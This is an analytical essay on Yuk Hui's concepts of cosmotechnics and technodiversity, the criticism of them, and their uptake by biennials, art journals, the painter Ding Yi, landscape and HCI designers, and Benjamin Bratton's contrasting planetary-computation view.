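# The influence of Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics on art, design and debates over plural AI

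## What do cosmotechnics and technodiversity mean, and how did they leave academic philosophy?

In the philosophy of technology, cosmotechnics is the idea that there have been many technologies, each dependent on a culture's picture of the cosmos and its sense of how people should live. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui set it out in a 2016 book, arguing against the common view that technology is one thing that some societies have developed further than others. A companion term, technodiversity, means a plurality of technologies based on different ways of knowing and living. Both terms have since spread to exhibitions, design research and debates about artificial intelligence.

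Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong, then wrote his doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. He now teaches at Erasmus University Rotterdam. In *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 1* (2022), he told the editor Brian Kuan Wood how the idea began. After about ten years of study, he noticed that nearly everything he had learned about technology came from Europe, with a little from America, yet all of it was treated as universal.

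### One technology or many

Much of that European material goes back to "The Question Concerning Technology", a lecture Martin Heidegger first gave in 1949. Heidegger contrasted the Greek *technē*, a word for both craft and art that he understood as bringing something forth, with modern technology, in which rivers and atoms count only as stock to order and exploit. Many readers in China and Japan accepted the contrast. Hui told Wood that they equated *technē* with their own traditions and modern technology with Westernisation. He complains that hardly anyone checked whether *technē* and those traditions matched. Heidegger ties *technē* to the question of Being, and according to Kitarō Nishida, who founded the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, Being was never the East's central question.

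In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui frames the problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for two statements that conflict although each has good grounds. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, in that people everywhere extend their organs with tools and store memory outside the body. The antithesis is that technology is not a human universal, because particular cosmologies enable and limit it in ways that go beyond function and usefulness. If so, there are many cosmotechnics rather than a single technology.

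The thesis comes from anthropology, above all from the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui (2016) explains where he disagrees with Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The wheel is a tendency, which humans arrive at because it works, while whether a wheel has spokes is a fact that results from many local accidents. Hui doubts that this explains why technologies diverged so widely and developed at such different speeds, so he adds cosmology and metaphysics to the account. This leads to his most provocative claim, that technics as certain European philosophers define it "never existed" in China. China had tools, but he thinks it lacked the concept through which Greek and later European philosophers reflected on them.

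Hui gives more support for the claim that concepts of technology differ than for the further claim, which does not follow from it, that technologies themselves differ. He told Wood that cosmology is always embodied in the invention, development and use of technologies. He also relies on Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, who warned that a Chinese and a European technique may involve similar materials and products and still rest on different assumptions about what exists and how one knows it. Chinese medicine, one of Hui's examples, fits this well because its treatments presuppose a different account of the body. Papermaking is a harder case, because one would have to show that Chinese cosmology changed how people made paper.

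In the 2017 essay, Hui briefly defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". The cosmos, the morality and how they are joined vary between cultures. For China, he describes this unification with two classical terms, *qi* and *dao*. *Qi* (器) means a tool or vessel, something that takes up space. It is a different word from the *qi* (氣) in qigong, which means breath or energy. *Dao* means the way. An ancient commentary on the Book of Changes places *dao* above forms and *qi* below them.

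Hui illustrates this with the story of Pao Ding, a butcher in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. When a duke asks him about butchering cows, Pao Ding says that he loves *dao*, which he ranks well above skill. When he started, he saw the whole animal, and three years later he saw only its parts. Now he works by intuition, without looking, and guides the blade along the gaps between bones and tendons. In Hui's retelling, a good butcher needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one needs a new knife every month because he hacks at bone. Pao Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years. The duke says that he now knows how to live.

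The gaps in the carcass belong to the order of nature, and *dao* is here literally a path through it. The knife is *qi*. It matters, but better steel would not produce the same result, and the knife becomes fully a knife only by following *dao*. The story also has a moral side, because the duke takes an account of butchery as a lesson in conduct. Hui warns that this is one example from antiquity. Much of his history concerns later efforts to reunite *qi* and *dao* in times of crisis, including the spread of Buddhism and the aftermath of the nineteenth-century Opium Wars. He argues that after those wars, Chinese thinkers understood too little about technology and looked too eagerly for equivalents between China and the West.

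The story of Pao Ding is weak evidence for many technologies because his knife is an ordinary one. He stands out for how he understands and uses it, but technodiversity requires technologies that are themselves different. If cosmologies shape what people invent, different cosmologies should be able to produce different technologies, and where only one technology remains, it has displaced the rest. Hui calls that condition a mono-technological culture, and using the one technology in varied ways does not change it. In *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics* (2023), a conversation with the art critic Barry Schwabsky, Hui recalls a video in which a man from an Indigenous group in Latin America explains an ancient cosmology at a blackboard until his iPhone rings. Hui asks how the phone relates to the cosmology. The man may use the phone in ways its makers never imagined, but that does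 not change its design, which the cosmology had no part in shaping.

An anecdote from Hui's first book better illustrates his idea. In the critic Bryan Norton's retelling in *Technology After Hegemony* (2022), a European programmer at a workshop of the W3C, the body that sets web standards, suggested ordering all objects like a family tree. Participants from China and Japan objected that their languages have several characters for relatives on the mother's and the father's side. They were arguing about the structure of the system before anyone had used it.

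Rivalry between states does not produce technodiversity either. Hui told the Argentine journalist Jorge Fontevecchia (2020) that countries are competing over whose version of the same technology is faster or more efficient, so there would still be only one technology if China won.

### The charge of essentialism

The Barcelona philosopher Montserrat Crespín Perales (2021), in *La encrucijada de la filosofía humanística de la tecnología*, makes the most forceful case that Hui's talk of Chinese and Western cosmologies is essentialist. She considers his antinomy a sham because he sides with the antithesis from the start and so begs the question. She also objects to phrases such as "Chinese philosophical mentality" and to his use of "East" for China, Japan and Korea together, which treat regions full of disagreement as uniform blocs. She calls this (self-)orientalism, an Asian author's adoption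 of a Western stereotype of Asia, and connects it with identity nationalism. Hui's aim of "overcoming modernity" was also the slogan of a 1942 Tokyo symposium steeped in Japanese ultranationalism, whose participants included Keiji Nishitani, a philosopher on whom Hui draws heavily. Norton, a friendlier reader, also finds that Hui's phrasing sometimes slips into an essentialist view of identity, as when he writes that each culture has its own cosmology, which comes from its geography and its people's imagination.

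Hui anticipated the objection at the end of the 2017 essay, where he separates himself from René Guénon, the French writer who opposed a sacred tradition to the modern world, and from Aleksandr Dugin, the Russian nationalist thinker. He says both turn tradition into a fixed substance. He wants cultures to reappropriate modern technology within their own frameworks rather than refuse it, and to do so without "falling back into war and fascism". In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, an essay for the art journal *Afterall*, he rejects even the idea of a Chinese or Japanese modernity because it risks relying on nationalism. He adds that non-modern knowledge needs a future, not just preservation. He told Schwabsky that cosmologies go out of date like other knowledge, and that nationality does not determine thinking, although an early education of the senses does. His example was Giuseppe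 Castiglione, an eighteenth-century Italian who became a painter at the Chinese court and combined the techniques of both traditions.

Hui's reply to the charge of traditionalism succeeds, since he wants to remake modern technology rather than return to the Zhou dynasty. Crespín Perales dismisses his disclaimers as unrequested excuses that give him away, but by that reasoning any denial would count against him. Her suggestion that "fragmenting the future" is a philosophical name for China's economic decoupling from the West is also strained. She concedes that Hui does not use the word "decoupling", and in 2017 he explicitly rejected a world order in which China or Russia simply takes America's place. Her criticism of the antinomy is half right. Hui told Wood that each statement is correct when taken alone, but in the same answer he restated the antithesis by concluding that cosmology constrains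 and motivates all technologies.

The charge of essentialism partly survives. Hui's demand that "every non-European culture" systematise its own cosmotechnics assumes that cultures are units, each with a history to recover, and he does not say who may speak for them. In his *Afterall* essay, he quotes the song of the Science Society of China, with words by the philosopher Hu Shi. The singers refuse to worship nature and promise to beat it, boil it and make it push wagons. To Hui, this shows a European view of nature going global. It could equally be called Chinese thought about technology, and he would need some reason beyond its modernity to leave it out of the tradition. He has partly conceded a related point. In 2022 he called the formula that Chinese thought is organic and Western thought mechanical "really problematic", partly because it can let orientalism back in, yet Crespín Perales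 quotes very similar wording from Hui's 2016 book. The reply clears Hui of nationalist aims but does not prevent others from using his vocabulary for nationalist ends.

### From Lüneburg to e-flux

Hui was working with people from the art world before the 2016 book came out. On 21 and 22 May 2014 he and the art historian Andreas Broeckmann held a symposium at Leuphana University of Lüneburg, in Germany, on *Les Immatériaux*. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard had staged this exhibition on telecommunications and new materials at the Centre Pompidou in Paris in 1985. The symposium programme, *30 Years after Les Immatériaux* (2014), lists Stiegler and several other scholars, the artists Florian Hecker and Tim Otto Roth, and Robin Mackay of Urbanomic, the small British press that published Hui's book on China two years later. A section of the book, "Anamnesis of the Postmodern", echoes the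 title of Hui's talk in Lüneburg, but it is unclear whether the book grew out of that meeting.

Urbanomic had readers in art as well as philosophy. It had co-published an anthology of accelerationism, a current of thought that looks to technology for a way out of capitalism. Hui criticises that anthology in his introduction, writing that to celebrate Prometheus as everyone's hero risks a subtler form of colonialism. Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist who founded the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam, helped extend the discussion by interviewing Hui. According to the institute, his first interview was for *e-flux journal*. The second, about the China book, ran in the philosophy journal *Parrhesia* and led to the institute's *Philosophy of Technology in China* (2017).

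e-flux was the most important outlet in bringing these ideas out of academic philosophy. It began in New York in the late 1990s as an e-mail service through which museums, galleries and biennials pay to announce their exhibitions, so curators around the world read it for work. Its journal, founded in 2008, is free online and publishes philosophy and politics alongside writing on art. It published Hui's essay on the "unhappy consciousness" of neoreactionaries, a far-right current close to Silicon Valley, in April 2017 and "Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics" that November. Curators who would not buy a monograph on Chinese metaphysics could read the antinomy, the definition of cosmotechnics and the story of the butcher in the second essay, which was illustrated in part with a work by the artists Gisela Motta and Leandro Lima. Hui cautioned that what he had written was not enough to make a programme.

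The terms reached Latin America through translations of Hui's essays. In 2020 the Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra published *Fragmentar el futuro*, a selection of his essays from 2017 to 2020 that includes the one on neoreactionaries. Ubu in São Paulo issued a Portuguese counterpart, *Tecnodiversidade*, which bibliographies date to 2020 or 2021. Gigena (2022) recalled in *La Nación* that Hui's name went viral in Argentina in May 2021, when social media users noticed that the vice-president, Cristina Kirchner, owned a copy of the Spanish book. Norwegian and Czech selections followed in 2022, the Czech one from the press of Prague's academy of arts and design.

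By then e-flux had also become Hui's book publisher, issuing *Art and Cosmotechnics* with the University of Minnesota Press. E-flux's announcement of the 18 November launch, also titled *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), presents the book as an answer to how experiences of art might help people rethink technology. In the 1930s Walter Benjamin had asked how photography and film changed the concept of art. Hui asks instead how art could change technology. He compares ways of handling opposition. Greek tragedy starts from a conflict that allows no compromise, as when Antigone must break either the law of her family or the law of her city. In *shanshui*, the Chinese painting of mountains and water, the opposites continue into each other. Hui treats both as kinds of logic and compares them with the feedback loops of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of self-regulating systems.

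Readers looking for contemporary art in Hui's book found little. Norton complains that Hui never says which artists today could do what Cézanne and Rilke did for Heidegger, and the reviewer for *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science, counted fifteen black-and-white reproductions, none of which Hui comments on directly. In *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 2* (2022), Wood asked him directly about artistic strategies. Hui replied that he is not an artist, art historian or critic, and that a concrete recipe, such as a parameter to add to an algorithm, would close down thinking. He did say that art institutions might still be flexible enough to experiment, which comes close to inviting curators to try but leaves them nearly all the practical decisions.

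It also makes influence hard to judge, because many people reached similar views without Hui. The anthropologist Philippe Descola had described several ways of dividing nature from culture, or not dividing them, years before 2016, and the philosopher Enrique Dussel had called for a dialogue of cultures beyond European modernity. Hui argues with both. The Centre Pompidou opened a show of plural modernities, with more than a thousand works, in October 2013. Work that reaches comparable conclusions from other sources counts as parallel work. Direct uptake means that an artist, curator, designer or engineer names Hui or uses his terms, and a shared liking for plurality or Daoism is not enough.

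## What do artists and curators do with Hui's terms?

Some people in the art world use Hui's terms to title or label existing work. A curator may instead draw on him to argue for what an exhibition should contain or how it should operate. An artist making work differently because of something Hui wrote would be a stronger sign of influence. Between 2021 and 2026, biennials, an art journal and a solo exhibition in Venice gave Hui or his terms a prominent place, mostly in the first two ways.

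### Invitations from the biennials

The 13th Gwangju Biennale opened in South Korea in April 2021. Its artistic directors, Defne Ayas and Natasha Ginwala, wanted to look for intelligence beyond the individual brain, including in healing practices, Indigenous life and animism. Their curatorial statement, *Minds Rising, Spirits Tuning*, argues for "the primacy of plurality". They want people to look for origins and influences in other ancestries as well as in dominant technological systems and "machinic vocabularies traceable to the West". This is close to Hui's objection to a mono-technological culture, but the statement does not name him.

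Hui does appear in the biennial's online journal, which reprinted *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview by Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, that *Noema* had published on 19 June 2020. In it, Hui explains cosmotechnics through *dao* and *qi* and contrasts a relational Chinese way of thinking with a Western search for substance, though he admits that he risks oversimplifying. Gardels suggests that this fits Herder's idea that truth depends on a homeland and the spirit of its people. Hui agrees but again rules out a return to tradition.

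The curators' idea of plurality differs from Hui's. His examples in the interview are mostly civilisations, above all China and Greece, whereas Ayas and Ginwala also include matriarchal systems and "queer technologies", which cut across civilisations. They could have reached their position through feminist and Indigenous thought without reading Hui.

The exhibition had around 450 works by 69 artists. *13th Gwangju Biennale Maps a Multiverse* (Jung, 2021) describes about a dozen of them and does not mention Hui either. Several of these combine an old cosmology with new technology. John Gerrard's *Corn Work (Corrib)* simulates four straw figures from Celtic paganism dancing in a circle. Gerrard used neural networks to make the dance endless and tied the scene to the sun and to the tides of the River Corrib in Galway. Lynn Hershman Leeson's *Twisted Gravity* purifies dirty water with electricity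 and plastic-eating bacteria while the image of a woman appears on etched panels. Jung connects the image with matriarchal wisdom.

The cosmology had no part in the design of Gerrard's neural networks, which would work the same way if he had animated a different subject. The same is true of the iPhone in Hui's anecdote. Hershman Leeson's sculpture is a better candidate because it is a working device, although nothing in Jung's account suggests that ideas about matriarchy determined how it cleans the water. The interview in the journal takes up Hui's terms directly, but the exhibition looks like independent work on similar ideas. A reference to Hui in the catalogue or on a wall label would change that judgement.

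The Venice Biennale invited Hui to speak in 2022 on the theme "Between the Enchantment of Technology and Technophobia" (La Biennale di Venezia, *Meetings on Art*, 2022). The theme starts from a remark by the Surrealist painter Leonora Carrington, who said she was the product of her mother's encounter with a machine. Hui was scheduled to give a keynote and then talk with Tishan Hsu and Jacqueline Humphries, two artists in that year's exhibition.

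The organisers wanted to discuss transhumanist optimism and the fear that machines will take over. Both are attitudes to technology as a single thing, and neither "cosmotechnics" nor "technodiversity" appears in the announcement. The invitation shows that the Biennale considered Hui an authority on technology, but is not evidence that his ideas influenced the art. Hsu and Humphries already had their places in the exhibition, and sharing a stage with him does not mean that either had worked from his books.

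The link is firmer at the 2025 Seoul Mediacity Biennale, whose curators credited cosmotechnics as an influence on their exhibition, according to the magazine *ArtReview*. Hui's own website reproduces the magazine's text as Digital Milieu's *Yuk Hui ranked #40 in ArtReview's Power 100* (2025). The text does not describe how the curators used the idea, for example by naming works they chose because of it.

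### A cosmotechnical issue of *Afterall*

The London art journal *Afterall* applied Hui's vocabulary to a whole issue, number 58. One distributor's listing, Chicago Reference's *Afterall* (2024), gives the date as Autumn/Winter 2024, while another, Les presses du réel's *Afterall*, gives 2025 and the title *Geo-Imaginaries of Technology*. The journal's contributor page, Afterall's *Elisa Adami*, dates the foreword to 6 October 2025, so the issue probably came out that autumn with a cover date about a year earlier.

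In *Foreword*, Adami and Mey call the issue's perspective "cosmotechnical" and credit the word to Hui. They mean that technology always depends on the geopolitical, cultural and environmental conditions in which people develop and use it. Many historians of technology would agree without drawing on Hui. Hui's definition is narrower, and the foreword leaves out the link he makes between the cosmos and a moral order. The editors keep his objection to defining technology through the Greek *technē* and his hope for technodiversity.

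The looser meaning gives the editors a reason to put AI, cyborgs, bioengineering and surfing in one issue, so it is a curatorial argument as well as a label, though a fairly general one. It also allows an article to count as cosmotechnical without any cosmology in it. One contributor, for example, writes about Flaka Haliti, who recycles concrete barriers and camouflage to take apart the imagery of war and nationalism in the former Yugoslavia.

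Li Qi's essay on Lawrence Lek comes closer to Hui's own concerns. Lek, a London-based artist of Malaysian-Chinese descent, sets his work in virtual replicas of Singapore and Beijing. Adami and Mey explain that Qi concentrates on two trilogies, *Sinofuturism* and *Smart City*, and coins the term "futuristic chinoiserie" for the way Europeans now imagine China in the AI race. Qi thinks the fascination in earlier European fantasies of China has given way to fear and xenophobia. Lek is both insider and outsider, and combines high technology with Chinese traditions and Buddhist and Daoist ideas. Qi's term is also a useful warning for Hui's admirers, since a European curator looking for "Chinese technology" could easily end up with another exotic fantasy.

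Lek did not need Hui to begin this work. *Sinofuturism (1839-2046 AD)* was first broadcast on 21 August 2016 (Lek, 2016), and Hui's book on China came out only that year. Lek built the piece from seven stereotypes of Chinese society: computing, copying, gaming, studying, addiction, labour and gambling. It presents China's technological development as a form of artificial intelligence. This is very different from *dao* and *qi*, and much of it belongs to the technological race that Hui wants countries to leave. The editors called the trilogy cosmotechnical some nine years after Lek had started it.

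Adeena Mey and Hui have written together about the "cybernetisation" of exhibitions, their term for how curators began to treat an exhibition as a system that takes in information and responds to it. *Afterall* had also already published an essay by Hui. These connections make the journal's choice of his vocabulary weaker evidence that the terms have spread widely than the same choice by strangers would be.

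Mey makes a more detailed curatorial argument in *Curating's Technological Unconscious*, an essay for the 2023 Helsinki Biennial. Mey goes back to curators of the 1960s and 1970s who tried to rebuild the museum as a centre of communication. Pontus Hultén, who later worked at the Centre Pompidou, drew this museum as four concentric circles. The outermost circle would receive unedited news by teleprinter. The second would hold workshops with tools ranging from hammers to computers, the third would hold exhibitions and performances, and the innermost would hold the collection, which he called memory.

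Mey thinks that people who write about exhibitions have largely forgotten this history. Curators now treat technology mostly as a theme or something to represent, and overlook the exhibition's own technical apparatus. Mey calls this neglected side the "technological unconscious", a phrase taken from Hui. Mey's focus on it is closer to what Hui is asking for than a display of many cosmologies would be, because it concerns how an exhibition works.

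Still, Mey was interpreting plans that the Helsinki curator, Joasia Krysa, had already made. Krysa had invited collectives and research institutions to curate with her as "curatorial intelligences". One of these intelligences was an AI by the artist Yehwan Song that proposed new groupings of works from the Helsinki Art Museum. Mey uses Hui's ideas to interpret the biennial and does not suggest that Krysa got her method from him.

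### Ding Yi in Venice

The exhibition *Cosmotechnics: Ding Yi as a Planetary Code* ran from 9 May to 22 November 2026 at the Fondazione Querini Stampalia, a cultural foundation in Venice, during the Biennale. Ding Yi, an abstract painter from Shanghai, has built his pictures from the signs + and × since 1988, when he began the series *Appearance of Crosses*. Political and expressionist painting dominated Chinese art at the time, and he wanted a mark that carried no message. Even his titles consist only of the series name, a year and a number.

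Fondazione Querini Stampalia's *Cosmotechnics* (2026), the host's account of the show, describes twelve new black-and-white paintings on basswood panels of the same size. They formed a constellation in spaces designed by the modernist architect Carlo Scarpa, and visitors wandered through it as they might through a Chinese garden. The show also included two steles that Ding Yi covered with his crosses. Steles are carved stones that many societies have used to mark graves and events. Seven older works dated back as far as the 1980s.

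The foundation says that the title is "borrowed" from Hui, but it uses the word loosely. It calls Ding Yi's practice "cosmotechnical" because it combines painting, sculpture and architecture, which is closer to the ordinary idea of mixed media. The curators, Alfredo Cramerotti and Auronda Scalera, say in their statement that Ding Yi and Scarpa share a concern with interval, proportion and balance. Neither explanation involves a moral order. Lu (2026) also departs from Hui's meaning in *The Permanence of Refusal*, introducing an interview with the artist for *ArtAsiaPacific*. Lu describes Hui's notion as the idea that the techniques of making art shape the universe and age-old value systems, but Hui's definition covers technical activities in general, not only art.

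Ding Yi told Lu that he first heard of Hui six or seven years earlier, when the curator Alexandra Munroe mentioned Hui in an interview, and that he then found Hui's books and started reading them. The curators proposed the exhibition's title, and Ding says it immediately resonated with him because Hui gave a philosophical version of what Ding "had already been doing by instinct". Around 2000, about sixteen years before Hui's first book on cosmotechnics, Ding had turned away from Shanghai's urban growth as his main subject and begun visiting ancient sites and studying how other civilisations saw the world.

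Hui may have had some later influence on Ding Yi. Ding Yi says that reading Hui confirmed that his travels to Tibet and Yunnan were more than nostalgia, and he exhibited in Lhasa in 2022 and Kunming in 2025, both after Munroe had mentioned Hui to him. For the Yunnan work, he consulted two scholars of the Naxi people, visited the region three times and painted from the Naxi system of twenty-eight lunar mansions, a set of constellations that differs from the Han Chinese one. Hui may have given him confidence to continue, but that is different from giving him a new method, and he attributes particular decisions to other influences. For example, he explains the black-and-white palette partly by the theme of the 2026 Biennale, "In Minor Keys", and by its curator's image of deep breathing.

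Ding Yi's explanation of the steles is even in tension with Hui's position. He says that Egyptians, Mayans, Romans and others independently arrived at something like a stele because the impulse to set things in stone is universal, while its meanings differ from culture to culture. This is very close to Leroi-Gourhan's distinction between technical tendencies and technical facts, which Hui considers insufficient.

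Ding Yi comes nearest to cosmotechnics when he explains why he works by hand. Asked why he has spent forty years on one mark and does not use a computer, he answers that he works without preparatory drawings, that each painting leads to the next, and that a machine would break the continuity of his thinking. He also calls the labour an act of resistance. This ties his technique to a way of living, much as the butcher's is in the *Zhuangzi*. Yet he settled on this method decades before he read Hui, and he does not mention Hui when he explains it. No artist in these exhibitions and publications credits Hui with changing how they make work, though Ding Yi, who says he has read Hui, comes closest.

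### From 40th to 9th

*ArtReview* took the Ding Yi exhibition as a sign of Hui's influence. The magazine's Power 100, an annual ranking of people who shape contemporary art, first ranked him in 2025, at 40th, and placed him 9th in 2026 (ArtReview, *Yuk Hui*, 2026).

The list is a collective opinion. A panel of 30 experts from around the world debated the 2026 ranking (ArtReview, 2026). Everyone on it must be alive, have been active that year and have had influence beyond their own locality. *The 2025 Power 100* (ArtReview, 2025) adds that thinkers can qualify without a recent book if their ideas have had a tangible effect. In *The Power 100* (2024), ArtReview explained that it keeps its panellists' names secret so that they can judge friends and colleagues freely, and warned that the list only looks like a sequence of facts.

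Hui's rise on ArtReview's list is good evidence that well-connected people in art talk about him and think he matters. It cannot show how many artists have read him or what they did afterwards, and nobody outside the magazine can check how the panel weighed him against a museum director or a collector. Demand for people who can speak about AI probably also helped him. ArtReview (2026) announced the 2026 list by saying that artists and thinkers dealing with technology and AI had "come into their own", and named Hui as leading the conversation.

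*ArtReview*'s reasons for his rank are also mixed. Besides the Ding Yi exhibition, it cites a Berlin symposium on technodiversity and Hui's book *Kant Machine*, which it says extends the ideas that made him influential, particularly cosmotechnics. But the symposium's organisers point out in ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* that Hui's latest book concentrates on AI and mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity. The art world is thus still taking up terms that Hui did not use in that book.

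Hui has also criticized some art made with new technology. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Artforum's interview with Yuk Hui* (2025) reports his conversation with the curator Daniel Birnbaum, published on 1 September 2025. In a passage quoted in HOLO's *Yuk Hui Yearns for Substance over Spectacle in Digital Art* (2025), Hui says he is more and more bored by works that use a random-number generator to convert data into images or sound.

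The complaint follows from Hui's philosophy, since an artist who makes such a work can replace rainfall data with share prices, changing the pictures without changing the technology. In *Augmentation of the Senses*, an essay for the National Gallery of Victoria in Melbourne, Hui observes that everyone knows art depends on its medium, yet the relation between digital art and its medium "remains unquestioned". *Planetary Thinking*, an interview with him in the art magazine *Kunstkritikk*, describes the alternative, technodiversity, as recovering forgotten techniques and finding ways of dealing with technology that start from other purposes, rather than producing more gadgets.

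By that standard, putting a non-Western cosmology into the same software would not be enough. Gerrard's dancers follow the sun and the tides, which gives them more structure than random numbers would, but the neural networks are still ordinary. Ding Yi avoids the problem by not using a computer in his studio. An artist who wants to use computers would have to change something in the system itself, and Hui has declined to prescribe how.

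## How do designers use Hui's ideas, and where does Benjamin Bratton differ?

Designers are better placed than painters or curators to do what Hui asks, because they decide how a device works before anyone uses it. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) called for new design practices, from agriculture to industrial production, that would transform industry instead of serving it. Designers who cite him have mostly responded with frameworks and proposals.

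### Wild machines

Zhang and Cantrell (2023) apply technodiversity to landscape architecture in *Cultivated Wildness*, an essay first published in the journal *Landscape Architecture Frontiers* in February 2021. The two, then at the University of Virginia, begin with scholars who regard wilderness as partly a social idea that leaves out many people and species. They want landscape architects to stop restoring a picture of past nature and to let plants, animals and learning machines develop in their own ways. The resulting place would be wild because no human had planned or fully understood it.

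Zhang and Cantrell's most detailed example is a simulation that scientists at the university's Link Lab modelled on the stormwater system of Norfolk, Virginia. A program controlled the valves of two retention ponds. It received the water depths and a 24-hour forecast of rain and tides, and earned a reward for preventing floods and keeping the ponds near a target level. The scientists gave it no human knowledge of drainage. After rain, it opened and closed the valves repeatedly, releasing a little water each time. This caused minor floods downstream but kept the total volume below a threshold. To Zhang and Cantrell, this result suggests that cities could manage the frequency of floods as well as their volume.

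At the end of the essay, Zhang and Cantrell take up Hui's argument that an ecology depends on diverse species, so an "ecology of machines" would depend on technodiversity. They illustrate it with precision farming, in which sensors monitor each plant and robotic arms water, fertilise and harvest it to raise productivity. If farmers everywhere adopt this as the standard solution, other cultural techniques disappear. A farmer could then own many different machines and still have only one way of thinking about plants. Zhang and Cantrell add that technodiversity means exploring a machine through different frameworks of knowledge rather than using it in different ways. This is close to Hui's own distinction, and more exact than most of what curators have written about him.

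However, they do not name a technique that precision farming has displaced, and their framework includes no particular cosmology or moral order. The stormwater program is also an awkward example for them, because they blame the monoculture on optimisation and the program itself optimises. It learns by maximising a reward that engineers chose, even if it finds surprising ways to do so.

*Algorithmic Cultivation*, a prototype that Cantrell developed with three colleagues, fits the argument better. It consists of lights, planters and a robotic arm that can carry tools to prune and water the plants. The team wanted to see how the plants responded to an algorithm and how the machine adjusted to them in turn, rather than to maximise growth. The equipment exists, but Zhang and Cantrell report no results from it, and they call their framework "never a technical blueprint". Cantrell had already published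 an article with two co-authors in 2017 on designing autonomy to create new wildness. Hui therefore seems to have given an existing project a further justification and a vocabulary, and there is no sign that his ideas changed how the robot works.

### Daoist priests and self-tracking apps

*Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026) is a study in human-computer interaction, the field that examines how people use computers and how to design for them. Zhu, Mah and Cho object that apps meant to help people reflect, such as activity trackers, usually treat reflection as one person reviewing data to improve. They went directly to Daoists, who live by a non-Western cosmology, to learn how they understand reflection.

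Between March and July 2025, the researchers interviewed eleven Daoist priests, four scholars, two practitioners and one person who was both a scholar and a practitioner. Twelve of the eighteen lived in Singapore. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and were in English or a mix of English and Mandarin. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

They arrived at three dimensions of reflection. In Stillness, people quiet their thoughts and let go of their social roles. One priest called his phone "noise" that interferes with this. Resonance means attending to one's breath and the surrounding situation. One participant said screen-time figures can help somewhat, but worried that they draw attention to the number and away from the person. Emergence means adjusting to the body, circumstances and natural cycles until the self seems less separate from them. An Indonesian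 practitioner said that he and his wife had cried over money that morning. In the past he would have asked why he was so useless, but now he looked for something he might learn from the difficulty.

Some of the design proposals would change what a device does. One tracker could delete its records at regular intervals, leaving users to interpret their experiences themselves. Another could express bad news through warmth or a change of shape instead of a chart that implies failure. Zhu and colleagues did not build either tracker, so it is unknown whether a self-erasing one would help people reflect or annoy them.

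The word "cosmotechnics" appears in only one paragraph of the study, near the end, just after the story of the butcher from the *Zhuangzi*. Zhu and colleagues define it accurately, including the moral order that *Afterall*'s editors left out, but their three dimensions would be the same without it. Hui's book on China matters slightly more to Resonance. Zhu and colleagues took that name from *gan-ying*, the "sympathetic response" between things in Chinese cosmology, and cite the book for the term. They draw directly on Hui here, but base their argument mainly on the interviews and the classical texts.

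The interviews also bear on the charge that Hui ties cosmologies to nations. The participant with the longest experience was an Italian priest who had practised for 45 years, and others were Dutch, Russian and American. People can evidently take up a cosmology that arose outside their own culture. The study cannot establish how much of this reflection is specifically Daoist, because Zhu and colleagues did not interview a comparison group. Buddhists, or people who simply meditate, might have described much the same thing.

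### An atlas with two sources

*Vertical Atlas* draws on both Hui and Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology and design at the University of California, San Diego. The book collects maps, essays, interviews and artworks from a four-year collaboration between the Dutch development organisation Hivos and Het Nieuwe Instituut, a design museum in Rotterdam. Its editors call Bratton's *The Stack* (2015), which describes technology as a set of layers, their "primary inspiration". They apply this model by starting with the human body and moving outwards through cities, states, cloud platforms and mines to views of the cosmos. They argue that an ordinary map cannot show how these layers interfere with one another, as when Chinese state companies own cobalt mines in Congo.

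They take from Hui the aim of questioning the single "mono-technological" future that large technology companies promote. They use cosmotechnics and technodiversity to mean very different "techno-cultural experiences". This is broader than Hui's usage, because people in Dakar and Dubai can experience the same phone network differently even though the technology is the same. Some of the maps are closer to Hui because they deal with how assumptions about reality shape what a technology does. The result is a book rather than a system, but such comparisons are useful because without them nobody could tell whether two infrastructures really differ.

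The editors use Bratton for the book's structure and Hui for its purpose. The combination works in an atlas, but it hides a disagreement. Bratton thinks philosophy should take its categories from the new machines, while Hui thinks it should question the machines from several traditions at once.

### Bratton's case for starting with machines

Planetary computation is Bratton's term for the Earth-wide system of sensors, satellites, cables, protocols and software. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, he told Nils Gilman of *Noema* that it is an "accidental megastructure", which people assembled piece by piece rather than as a single giant computer. He divides it into six layers: earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user.

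Bratton directs Antikythera, a research program launched by the One Project foundation and the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that publishes *Noema*. It is named after a Greek astronomical device from about 200 BC, found in a shipwreck in 1901. Its five subjects include machine intelligence, simulation, economic planning and the geopolitics of computing. The program announced a design studio for February to June 2023 in Los Angeles, Mexico City and Seoul, where more than 70 philosophers, scientists and designers were due to take part. Bratton borrowed the studio format from architecture schools, but participants work on software and systems instead of buildings. He prefers projects whose designers cannot tell in advance whether success would be wonderful or terrible.

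Climate change is Bratton's best argument for beginning with machines, because scientists understand it through supercomputer simulations of the Earth's past, present and future. Computation is a tool for changing the world, but Bratton also calls it an "epistemological" technology because it reveals things about the world that people could not otherwise have conceived. He complains that much European philosophy looks down on "mere calculation" and seeks depth in whatever nobody can compute. A philosopher who does that will miss the source of some of the most important new knowledge.

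The program's site, Antikythera, extends the argument to AI. It compares asking whether AI thinks by Kant's standards to asking whether a creature discovered in the New World is an animal by Aristotle's definition, and argues that we should revise the category to fit the new evidence. *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation* (Bratton, 2025), a summary of a talk Bratton gave in San Francisco on 29 January 2025, likewise argues that technology has outpaced theory and that philosophy has to catch up.

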